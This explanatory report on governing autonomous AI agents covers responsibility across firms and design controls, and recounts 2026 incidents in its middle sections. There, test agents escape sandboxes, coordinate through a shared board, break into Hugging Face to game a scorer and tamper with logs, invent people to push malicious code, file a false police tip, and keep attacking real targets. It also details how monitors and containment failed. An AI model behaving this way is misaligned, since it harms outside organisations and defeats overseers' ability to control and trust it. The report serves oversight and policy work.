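# Governing autonomous AI agents: design requirements, user accountability, developer duties and independent evaluation

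## What is an autonomous AI agent, and who can be made responsible for it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, such as running code or making purchases, with limited supervision. Most current agents are built around a large language model, the kind of program that also powers chatbots such as ChatGPT. Other software connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a payment service or a company's customer records. Unlike a chatbot that only produces text for a person to read, an agent changes something outside the conversation, often in many steps and without asking its user at each one. Several firms and at least one user usually influence what an agent does, and it is often unclear which of them should have prevented a bad result.

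There is no generally accepted definition of an AI agent. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) require only that a system can sense its surroundings and act on them by itself in pursuit of a goal, which would include a robot arm that opens doors. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) needed a test they could apply to the 30 widely used products surveyed in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*. They count a system as an agent if it can do most of a task by itself, reach a broadly stated goal through at least three tool calls of its own, alter its surroundings (in practice, write access to a computer and a choice of tools), and cope with vague instructions and unfamiliar tasks.

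*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a 2023 OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, treats being an agent as a matter of degree instead of drawing a line between agents and other AI systems. It describes a system's "agenticness", which rises with the difficulty of the goal, the complexity of the environment, the system's ability to adapt, and its ability to work without supervision. A scale is more useful for governance than a dividing line because one product can move along it. ChatGPT may answer a question and then operate a website in the same window, and Staufer and colleagues point out that users may not foresee which requests lead to real actions.

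In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, the legal scholars Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) argue that only the human user has "goal autonomy", the power to set the aim, while the agent has "solution autonomy", the power to work out the means. This matters for responsibility because the user may not have chosen, or even imagined, the action that does the harm.

### One request, five parties

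Suppose a traveller asks the assistant on a travel agency's website to book flights and a hotel for three nights in Lisbon in March, for no more than 900 euros. The traveller is the user, the person who gives the agent its task. The travel agency is the deployer, because it provides the agent to its customers. It bought the assistant from a software firm, the agent builder. That firm connected a language model to flight search, hotel search and a payment service, wrote the assistant's standing instructions and decided what it may do without asking. Another company, the developer, trained the model and may not know that the travel agency exists.

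The agent then works in a loop. First the model plans by breaking the goal into smaller ones: find flights, find a hotel, compare the total with the budget, pay. The quality of the plan depends mainly on how the developer trained the model and partly on the builder's instructions. Next the agent calls a tool. The model writes a request for flights on certain dates, and the builder's software passes it to the search service if the agent's permissions allow it. The results go back into the model, which uses them in the next step. If the cheapest flights cost 520 euros, the agent might try a day earlier. The loop continues until the agent reaches the goal, gives up, or hits a limit that the builder or the deployer has set.

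Suppose the agent pays for the flights before looking at hotels. The fare is non-refundable and the cheapest available room costs 600 euros, so the trip comes to 1,120 euros, 220 over budget. The agent has also placed holds on rooms at two guesthouses and never released them. One of the owners, a third party who has no contract with anyone behind the agent, turns guests away because of the hold.

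Shavit and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and the agent buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. By the time the user notices, it is too late for a refund. Any of four parties could have prevented the loss. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the firm running the agent could have required approval for purchases, the user could have shopped without the agent, and the airline could have required a human's consent. Each can therefore blame the others, and in the worst case the blame falls on somebody who had no reasonable way to prevent the loss.

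One company may hold several of these roles. OpenAI is developer, builder and deployer of its ChatGPT Agent. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, builds its Breeze agents on OpenAI's models, and its business customers configure and deploy them. Staufer and colleagues describe this as a joint product in which neither the platform nor the business customer can fully see or control the other's part. There is much less variety among developers, since almost all of the 30 products rely on the GPT, Claude or Gemini model families. A fault in one model can therefore affect many agents, though evaluators also have fewer models to examine.

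The same term can refer to different parties in different sources, which makes them easy to confuse. The European Union's AI Act calls the developer a "provider" and a bank that puts an agent to work a "deployer". Reed and colleagues call that bank the "user" and keep "deployer" for the firms in between, which adapt the model. In OpenAI's white paper, "system deployer" covers both the agent builder and the deployer in the Lisbon example.

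Shavit and colleagues hold that at least one "human entity", meaning a person, company or other legal body, rather than the agent itself, should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm that an agent causes. They mention scholars who would instead give agents legal personhood and require insurance, though a person or firm would still have to pay the premiums.

### Why rules written for chatbots fit badly

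In November 2022 a chatbot on Air Canada's website wrongly offered a customer a discounted bereavement fare, and in February 2024 a tribunal held the airline to the promise. Gabriel and colleagues cite the dispute as a sign of the liabilities to come with agents. Responsibility was fairly simple to assign in that case, because it involved one company, one customer and one written statement. Staufer and colleagues note that chatbots often cause harm when people act on what they have read, whereas agents can cause it directly. Safeguards for a chatbot can therefore focus on the point where someone reads its output, by filtering the text, disclosing that a machine wrote it or advising the reader to check it. An agent may cause harm without anyone reading its output first.

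Part of the reason is that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks that they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a running record kept by a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. A person who must approve actions in rapid succession has little time to consider each, and both the OpenAI white paper and Reed and colleagues warn that people can end up approving actions without scrutiny. Small error rates also compound over long chains of actions. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and errors at different steps are independent, it completes a 50-step task without error only about 60% of the time (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605).

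Some of those errors are permanent. A user can ignore a bad answer but can't unsend an e-mail or recover a non-refundable fare. Shavit and colleagues sensibly conclude that actions people can review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than actions that need approval beforehand.

Often nobody supervises an agent while it works. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined at the end of 2025, six can start on a trigger such as an incoming e-mail and carry out the task with no human involvement. Five give users no easy way to intervene before the agent has finished. Twelve either offer no monitoring of use or only notify users when they reach a usage limit. Four that act autonomously have no documented way to stop them. These counts come from public documents, so some of the missing controls may exist but be undocumented, though customers choosing an agent rely on the same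 documents.

Dividing the work among firms makes responsibility harder to assign. Regulators usually place duties on the business carrying out an activity, assuming that it knows the risks and can control them. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a firm that uses an agent may not know the risks: its suppliers may keep what they know confidential, a supplier may have created a risk without noticing, or the risk may come only from combining several suppliers' technology and first appear when the agent is in use.

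Reed and colleagues find that the law making employers answer for their staff is not a sufficient model for AI agents. An agent's errors are harder to foresee than an employee's, its tolerance for risk may differ from the firm's in ways that are hard to identify, and its explanation for a decision may not reflect how it reached that decision. They would keep the regulated firm primarily responsible and extend the inquiry to its suppliers, according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented. That seems right for the Lisbon trip, because the traveller dealt only with the travel agency, which could not have retrained the model.

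### OpenAI's 2023 white paper and what has changed since

The white paper was an early attempt to spell out such shared responsibility. Shavit and colleagues named three main parties, the model developer, the system deployer and the user, and proposed seven practices. Whoever deploys or uses an agent should first test whether it suits the task. Some actions should require a person's approval, and others should be off limits. Developers should build in cautious defaults, such as assuming that users would rather not spend money. Users should be able to see what the agent does and how it reasons. A second AI system should monitor the agent where people cannot keep up. In high-stakes dealings, outsiders should be able to find out whose agent they are dealing with. Lastly, the user should always be able to shut down the agent and any further agents it has started. The practices were meant as an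 agreed baseline, so that after an accident one could ask which party had departed from it. As a developer, OpenAI had an obvious interest in a scheme that also gives duties to others, and its staff left open how responsibility should be divided.

They were writing when the technology barely existed. By their own account, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, could complete only a limited range of real-world tasks. METR now measures progress by a "time horizon", the length of task at which it predicts an agent will succeed half the time. Task length is counted in the hours a human expert needs, so the time horizon measures difficulty and does not mean the agent can run alone for that long. Until this autumn, METR considered its measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It has since added longer tasks and published new results in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model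 capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

Most of that progress is in work that a computer can check. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Yet agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help, according to OpenAI's November figures, which Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents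 ace 79% of training-run checks*. An agent that can complete tasks of a few days but still fail at tasks of a few hours is difficult to supervise, because it is hard to predict from its successes where it will fail.

Agents are also used outside the laboratory. In *GPT-6 Astra*, its announcement of the model, OpenAI advertises help with online forms, calendars and apartment hunting. Businesses are adopting agents unevenly. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion reported scaling up agents, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. The survey's 1,719 respondents, in 97 countries, described their own employers, and Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, cautions against reading the survey as a count of all firms.

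Two gaps that Shavit and colleagues acknowledged in their white paper have since become practical problems. Their practices did not cover the hijacking of agents by attackers. For two of five browser agents, Staufer and colleagues found documented cases of prompt injection, in which text on a web page can act as a command to the agent. Shavit and colleagues also doubted that existing sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test software, could hold highly capable agents, and in 2026 agents did get out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Companies have also adopted the seven practices unevenly. For 25 of the 30 products in the index, they disclose no internal safety results, and only ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests so that the receiving site can verify where they came from.

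### Six functions of control

A governance tool is a rule, standard, duty, liability or institution meant to change how people build, run or test agents. It can contribute to control in six ways, though few tools contribute in more than two or three.

| Function | What it means | In the Lisbon example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | Keep the harmful action from happening | The payment service blocks any purchase until flights and hotel together fit the budget |
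| Detect | Notice the action, or its approach, in time to respond | A monitor alerts the travel agency that the agent has paid for flights without a hotel |
| Stop | Halt the agent and limit the damage | The travel agency cuts off the agent's access to payment and releases the rooms |
| Attribute | Establish which agent acted and who answers for it | The guesthouse owner traces the abandoned holds to the travel agency |
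| Compensate | Make good the loss | One of the firms pays the traveller and the guesthouse owner |
| Learn | Keep the same failure from recurring, at other firms too | The builder corrects the order of steps and warns other builders |

The list covers more than compliance departments usually do. Reed and colleagues found the same four stages of governance in the AI Act and in the regulation of online platforms, data protection and finance: identify risks, put safeguards in place, monitor for failure, and improve the safeguards. All four happen inside the firm, and none tells the guesthouse owner who is responsible or provides compensation. Gabriel and colleagues call for some of what is missing, including logs of agents' actions, redress for errors and industry-wide systems for reporting incidents. Compared with the table, the seven practices of 2023 are strong on prevention, detection and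 stopping, and one concerns attribution. None provides for compensating victims or sharing the lessons of a failure with other firms.

The functions also depend on one another. Nobody can stop an agent whose misbehaviour has gone unnoticed, and a victim who cannot find out whose agent did the damage cannot claim compensation from anyone. Compensation can also help prevent harm, because a firm that expects to pay for harm has a reason to avoid it. Shavit and colleagues treat creating that incentive as a key goal of allocating accountability. The incentive is weak, however, where the firm cannot foresee what its agent will do, and weaker still where the loss is larger than the firm could pay.

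## What did AI agents do outside their test environments in 2026?

Between January and July 2026, AI agents that should have been working on test exercises acted on the computers, accounts and websites of outside organisations. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have disclosed such cases. Most arose in cyber evaluations, in which testers measure how well an agent can hack by telling it to break into a simulated network. The testers usually switch off the filters that stop released products from helping with attacks, because the filters would affect the result. The test environment is then the main protection for everyone outside it.

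Responsibility falls on fewer parties here than in the Lisbon example. A developer testing its own model is usually the agent's builder, deployer and user, unless it hires a contractor or lets a public body run the test. The affected organisations were third parties with no reason to expect an agent.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious case was an intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces it to training runs two months earlier. On 12 May, an agent that could not find a file it needed for its task left a note for other agents in a software service that many of them shared. The next day, other agents found such notes and began adding their own. OpenAI had meant these agents to work separately, but they could now communicate through the notes. By 26 May, some had also reached the internet without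 permission. Around the same time, an internal team observed both the messages and the internet access.

On 26 June, agents working on the ExploitGym cyber evaluation gained administrator rights over the shared service. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day, and on-call staff traced the activity to the evaluation but said there was no need to stop it. The agents continued for another week, until their traffic caused an outage late on 4 July. On 5 July OpenAI opened a security incident, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Rebuilding the service also erased the message board. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July, and by the end of 8 July the agents had a new message board and internet access.

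On 10 July an agent found login credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and shared them on the board. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. The agents took under 13 hours to go from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level control over several groups of servers. They ran code on 41 servers, copied four private code repositories, and took internal credentials and some private data, including a 731-megabyte file from one user's account. They also used four accounts on other companies' services.

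Hugging Face found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, and OpenAI reported no effect on its own customers' data. The damage was therefore mainly stolen data and credentials, plus the work of rebuilding systems. The agents could have done far more harm with the access they had.

OpenAI gave investigators from METR and from Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, access to transcripts from the week of the intrusion. They found that about 1,200 agents sent some 70,000 messages on the message board, and about 700 of those agents went on to take part in the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Each agent counted was a single run of a model with its own task, so the 700 were many copies of two models. Before the investigators' findings were published, outsiders had thought one or two agents were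 involved (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*).

METR and Redwood also found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could get it to accept answers they had not obtained legitimately. In its first disclosure, OpenAI (2026) had stated that the models broke in to obtain the solutions to ExploitGym, but the investigators found that the agents could already produce an answer to any task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the attack could not have raised the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer never ran the check they were trying to defeat.

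Some agents refused to take part, and one described the activity on the board as "clearly unethical" in its written reasoning. Another paused after noting that its task did not cover attacking an outside company, but it resumed when a different agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation. A rule that agents must wait for permission offers little protection if another agent can grant it.

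### Who detected the intrusion

Hugging Face detected an intrusion into its systems several days before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company's monitoring, which uses language models to sort security alerts, flagged the intrusion earlier that week. The company shut the intruder out, rebuilt the affected machines and informed law enforcement. From a log of more than 17,000 events, it could tell that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used or who was running it.

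Hugging Face first tried to analyse the log with commercial AI models. Their safety filters could not distinguish a victim's investigation from an attack, so they blocked the requests. Such safeguards had been off for the attacking agents. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines.

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July an OpenAI alert flagged unusual activity in the company's research systems, where agents had just gained administrator access to a group of servers. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in response to the break-in. OpenAI publicly disclosed its role on 21 July.

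In that disclosure, OpenAI credited Hugging Face with stopping the attack on Hugging Face's systems, but also wrote that OpenAI's security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally. This is accurate but easy to misread, because the alert of 19 July concerned what agents were doing to OpenAI's systems, six days after the intrusion at Hugging Face had ended. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone that weekend, establishing whose they were might have taken much longer.

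### The safeguards and the missed warnings

An internal OpenAI research model, used by only a small number of staff, caused most of the damage. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for collaboration between agents. It was about as large as the company's released GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a lesser part. Rules that take effect only when a product is released do not cover a developer's internal testing and use of its models.

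Both models ran without the protections of OpenAI's public products, such as filters against misuse and a second system that reviews an agent's actions. OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. It used them on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI's staff believe the monitors in use by August would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

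The difficulty of the tasks made matters worse. ExploitGym contains 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents rarely gave up, and some took greater risks the longer they worked.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarizes the technical report as a series of warnings that the company missed or did not act on. People inside OpenAI knew of the message board in late May and again on 27 June, both before the intrusion. But the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the board or what communication between agents might mean. They dealt with compromised software, fixed the flaws they knew about and let the tests restart.

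Detection had therefore worked three times by 5 July, though it failed during the intrusion itself. The people who noticed something had no reliable way to reach the people who could stop it. The staff on call on 27 June had an alert, knew its cause and could have recommended a halt. OpenAI concedes that weaknesses in how it escalated early signs contributed to the incident. This matters for governance because OpenAI would have partly met a rule that required monitoring.

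### AISI's evaluation

AISI, which tests advanced models for the British government, had an incident of its own that began less than a week after OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's *Incident Report* covers an exercise in which agents running on seven models made 122 attempts to break into simulated networks. In ten runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents went beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Most came from one long sequence by a single Mythos 5 agent, so the count is a poor guide to how often a model would behave this way.

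In the worst sequence, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several people to press for its approval, but a human maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, though it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because someone was vigilant. Agents in separate runs also found one another, as OpenAI's agents had. One left public messages with instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents used what it had left behind.

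AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access in this case, so none of them escaped. The access was meant to let them download tools and work in conditions like those of a human attacker. OpenAI (2026), in a statement on tests by outside partners, notes that the instructions listed some systems as out of bounds but did not cover how agents were allowed to use the open internet. AISI also found that faulty instructions in some runs had led the agent to conclude that it could solve the task only by going outside the exercise. Those instructions were only part of the cause, because agents also went outside the exercise in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task.

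AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine on the morning of 28 July, three days after the activity began. Staff then ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour. Nobody had been watching the evaluation as it ran, which AISI now regards as a mistake.

### Irregular's misconfigured tests

Irregular is a security company that builds and runs cyber evaluations for several developers. Neither the company nor its clients knew that its test environment was connected to the internet, and agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all used the connection to reach real systems.

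Two days after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July, Anthropic began to review 141,006 past test runs, and within a day it had identified three incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the agents had been told to break into a fictional target and incorrectly told that they had no internet access. In the most serious incident, the fictional company shared its name with a real website's domain, and agents in four runs attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, an agent published malicious software that was available for about an hour. Fifteen real systems ran it, including one at a security firm, and the agent used that firm's credentials to continue its attack. In the third, an agent scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

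The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs but never stopped the attack for that reason. Mythos 5 considered the possibility but reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped, but only after it had broken in. Anthropic finds the pattern encouraging because the newest model behaved best, but rightly warns against concluding much from three incidents that also differed in other ways.

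In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic's staff found a fourth incident that the first review had missed. It dated from January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. They then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), found no further case of similar severity.

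OpenAI learned of its case from Irregular on 29 July and disclosed it on 4 August. In this case too, a fictional target shared its name with a real domain. The agent broke into the real website and operated it with credentials it had found, though Irregular has identified no impact beyond the site's own data.

Meta disclosed a similar incident a day or two later, according to CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta says its AI model hacked another company*, quotes the company's explanation that a "misconfiguration" during testing by Irregular had let a model reach the internet, where it exploited a weakness in another firm's service. Meta promised a report after its investigation. By then, one contractor's error had affected the tests of three competing developers.

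### The false police tip and other cases from October

In September OpenAI disclosed six further reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour by its models. On 9 October Anthropic disclosed a second batch of cases, many of them outside cyber testing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds: running commands on an outside server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching data that required a fee or an access code, and getting round limits on a tool for reading web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic notified those agencies, briefed the White House and described the real-world impact as minimal.

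On 18 July, an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a tip through a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, claiming that it might have seen someone near the scene. The agent had been assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's acknowledgement that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

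The tip went to spam and no detective received it. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them on 7 October, and they called the delay unacceptable. The tip did almost no direct harm, but it corrects the impression the other cases may give that such incidents require hacking ability or an especially capable model. This one required only an agent with a vague task and access to a website that accepts messages from the public.

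### Misconfiguration, unclear instructions and deliberate circumvention

The agents reached outsiders in different ways. In Irregular's tests, somebody had left a connection open by mistake. AISI had opened the connection on purpose, but the instructions were unclear about what an agent was allowed to do with it. The police tip also resulted from a gap in the instructions. At OpenAI, agents broke through controls the company had built to contain them.

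These causes need different remedies. A tester can check for an open connection before starting and can write down a missing prohibition. Neither step would have been enough at OpenAI, which had tested its sandbox beforehand and still lost control of it through previously unknown flaws.

A faulty set-up does not fully explain the other cases either. In July Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, meaning a failure to train a model to behave as its developer intends. A month later, the company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to both. Anthropic said the models had explained away evidence that the targets were real and had been willing to do harm for a narrow task. The later view is more convincing, since an open connection explains how Opus 4.7 reached a real company but not why it continued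 after recognising that the company was real.

Agents that kept going when they should have stopped appear in nearly every case, and so does late discovery.

| Case | When agents acted | When those responsible found out | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's evaluation | From 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| Hugging Face intrusion | From 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| False police tip | 18 July | By 7 October | Up to 81 days |
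| Anthropic's first three cases at Irregular | From April | 24 July | About 3 months for the earliest |
| Anthropic's fourth case at Irregular | January | August | About 7 months |

The longest delays occurred in cases where nothing drew attention and someone had to search old records. Anthropic began such a search only because OpenAI had made a public disclosure, which itself followed one by Hugging Face.

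Ordinary precautions by outsiders did much to limit the harm. Hugging Face's monitoring caught the intrusion, a maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a website automatically removed the software that Anthropic's agent had published there. However, Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations in its July disclosure, and neither had noticed the break-in.

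## What can be required of an agent's design?

Seven controls recur in official guidance and draft laws on how to build AI agents. Most come from ordinary computer security and were designed for employees and for programs that follow fixed steps. An agent chooses its own steps, so companies have to adapt the controls, and some of them become less reliable.

| Requirement | What it means | Main function | Main cost |
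|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The agent gets only the tools, data and spending power that its task needs | Prevent | The agent can do less, and someone must work out its needs in advance |
| Isolation | The agent runs in a closed environment with few or no connections to other systems | Prevent | Useful work and realistic tests become harder |
| Approval gate | The agent must stop until a person or a separate check allows the next action | Prevent, stop | Delay and reviewers' attention |
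| Action log | A record of what the agent did, kept where the agent cannot change it | Attribute, detect | Storage, and the labour of reading it |
| Automatic monitoring | Software, often another AI model, watches the agent and raises an alarm | Detect | Computing power and false alarms |
| Agent identifier | A credential shows other systems that an agent is acting and who answers for it | Attribute | Shared standards and an up-to-date register |
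| Interruption and shutdown | People can pause the agent or end its work | Stop | Half-finished tasks and disruption for those who rely on it |

### Mostly voluntary so far

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) covers all seven. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a Singapore government agency, launched it on 22 January and revised it on 20 May after comments from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. For more detail on security, IMDA refers companies to draft guidance from Singapore's Cyber Security Agency. That guidance includes "taint tracing", which means mapping the routes untrusted data, such as web page text, could take through a company's agents.

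The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an AI Agent Standards Initiative. Its work on identity includes a February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. Much of the paper consists of questions to industry, such as how agents differ from other software and which existing standards could be adapted to them.

Two bills in Congress would go further. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler. The bill would give NIST a year to write standards for deploying agents securely, including tamper-proof logs and a "continuous, machine-readable inventory of all AI agents" in an organisation. The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would press federal contractors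 to meet them when bidding for new work, and the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, would help ensure civilian agencies apply them. Its supporters include Palo Alto Networks and Infoblox, which sell network security and could expect business from it.

The U.S. Congress's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would impose a legal duty, but only on companies with very large AI revenues. Neither bill has become law, and none of these documents currently requires a private company to build any of the seven controls.

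### Least privilege and isolation

For the Lisbon assistant, least privilege could mean a payment card with a limit of 900 euros. The limit would have prevented overspending and capped the loss, but it would not have improved the agent's plan. The agent could still have bought the non-refundable flights first and left the traveller without a hotel.

Companies can make such limits specific. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy firm, uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly cycle, the human resources director issues a credential that sets out which employee records the agent may use, which expenses it may accept and how much it may transfer in total. Dedicated hardware checks every action and blocks any that the credential doesn't allow. The agent works with reference codes and never receives salaries or bank details, so nobody can trick it into revealing them.

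IMDA prefers limits enforced by the surrounding software over instructions in the model's prompt, which an agent may "forget" or an attacker may bypass. Tests by Google and several Singaporean agencies support this preference. In some runs, an agent using a web browser to examine other companies' chatbots went to arbitrary web addresses because a chatbot told it to. A list of permitted sites would have blocked those visits whatever the agent decided. Most of IMDA's other cases come from the companies involved and include little about failure rates, so they are better evidence of what firms can build than of how well it works.

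Tight permissions also make agents less useful. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, gives its 26 internal agents as much company information as possible so that they can, for instance, warn engineers that a planned upgrade falls on the same day as a marketing campaign. For an agent that talks to outsiders, the company prepares a separate, restricted set of data, and employees vet incoming messages before the agent sees them. This division is reasonable, but the vetting takes up much of the labour that the agent was supposed to save.

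OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes a less obvious drawback of restricting agents. The company found that its models had learned during training to probe their surroundings, particularly when the tools or internet access they expected were missing or broken. A model trained to persist may treat a restriction as another obstacle to overcome. Restrictions therefore work better if the agent can also report that a task is impossible and stop without penalty. OpenAI's training now rewards models for doing this.

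Isolation failed at OpenAI because agents in a test environment with no direct internet access could reach a shared service that was connected. An environment's isolation therefore also depends on the services it uses. OpenAI has since put two independent layers of network control around its riskiest work, so that a single failure should not let an agent out. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers expect that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. This is a good reason to combine isolation with other controls, but isolation is still worth maintaining because every extra barrier gives monitors more time to notice an escape attempt.

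Such restrictions can seriously disrupt a developer's research. OpenAI at first blocked all outgoing connections from the affected research environment, and also paused some training. Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, was still on hold in late August. OpenAI described the cost and delay to its research as significant.

A deployer with less at stake can start with narrow access and widen it later. GovTech, which builds digital services for Singapore's government, first gave coding agents only to its own staff, on low-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. During that period, it built central logging and a controlled way of connecting to approved tools before offering the agents to other agencies.

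### Approval gates and the limits of attention

IMDA recommends approval gates for high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data, and for irreversible ones, such as payments. It also recommends them for actions that are unusual for the agent and any that users reserve for themselves. If no reviewer is available, the agent should not go ahead.

Dayos, a software company, requires human approval for only some of the requests its IT help desk agent handles. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review it. The agent now handles 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault but an engineer must approve the repair. The agent may not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes.

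Such restraint is needed because reviewers tire and come to trust a system that has usually been right, a tendency known as automation bias. IMDA advises companies to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's action and how quickly they respond, since few rejections and fast answers may indicate that people are approving actions without checking them. It gives no figures on how common this is and no threshold for concern.

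A deployer cannot tell from an approval rate alone whether reviewers are checking an agent's requests. A reviewer who approves 98% of requests may be inattentive, or the agent may be right 98% of the time. The deployer could learn more by occasionally inserting a request that should be rejected and counting how many reviewers notice.

An invented example shows how volume alone can make a conscientious reviewer ineffective. The reviewer has one hour a day. A careful check takes three minutes and catches 90% of harmful requests. Once there is no time left for careful checks, the reviewer only glances at the remaining requests, which takes almost no time and catches 10% of the harmful ones. One request in 100 is harmful, and the reviewer cannot tell in advance which requests need care.

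| Requests per day | Share checked carefully | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100% | 90% | 0.02 |
| 100 | 20% | 26% | 0.74 |
| 400 | 5% | 14% | 3.44 |

Requests grow 20-fold from the top row to the bottom, while missed harmful requests grow 172-fold. Suppose that an automatic filter selects 20 of the 400 requests for review, and that these contain 80% of the harmful ones. The reviewer then catches 72% of all harmful requests in the same hour, even though the other 380 requests pass without review. If the filter chose at random, the reviewer would catch 4.5%. Asking for fewer approvals can therefore make a gate safer, but only if the company can tell which actions are dangerous. The example also overstates the reviewer's performance, because it assumes that the reviewer stays equally careful through a long run of harmless requests.

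Good design can reduce some of the attention needed to review an agent's actions. Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, reads files freely but needs approval to change them, and it explains complicated commands in plain language. It requires new approval for a suspicious command even if the user has already approved commands of that pattern. GovTech lets its users run some commands without approval inside a closed environment, so isolation replaces some of the review.

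### Logs and automatic monitoring

People need a log to reconstruct what an agent did, although the log itself does not prevent anything. The agent must not be able to alter it. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with logs while attempting to trick the automatic scorer. By OpenAI's own account, the protection of its logs worked although several other safeguards failed, since none of the attempts the company observed changed the records that its scorers and monitors used. OpenAI also saw little sign that the agents were trying to deceive human reviewers.

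Reading the logs is the harder problem, because agents produce records much faster than people can examine them. Anthropic's fourth case at Irregular went unnoticed in its records for about seven months. IMDA suggests concentrating on risky activities, such as payments and database changes, and setting automatic alerts for events such as repeated attempts to use a forbidden tool. Other AI models can look for patterns that fixed rules would miss.

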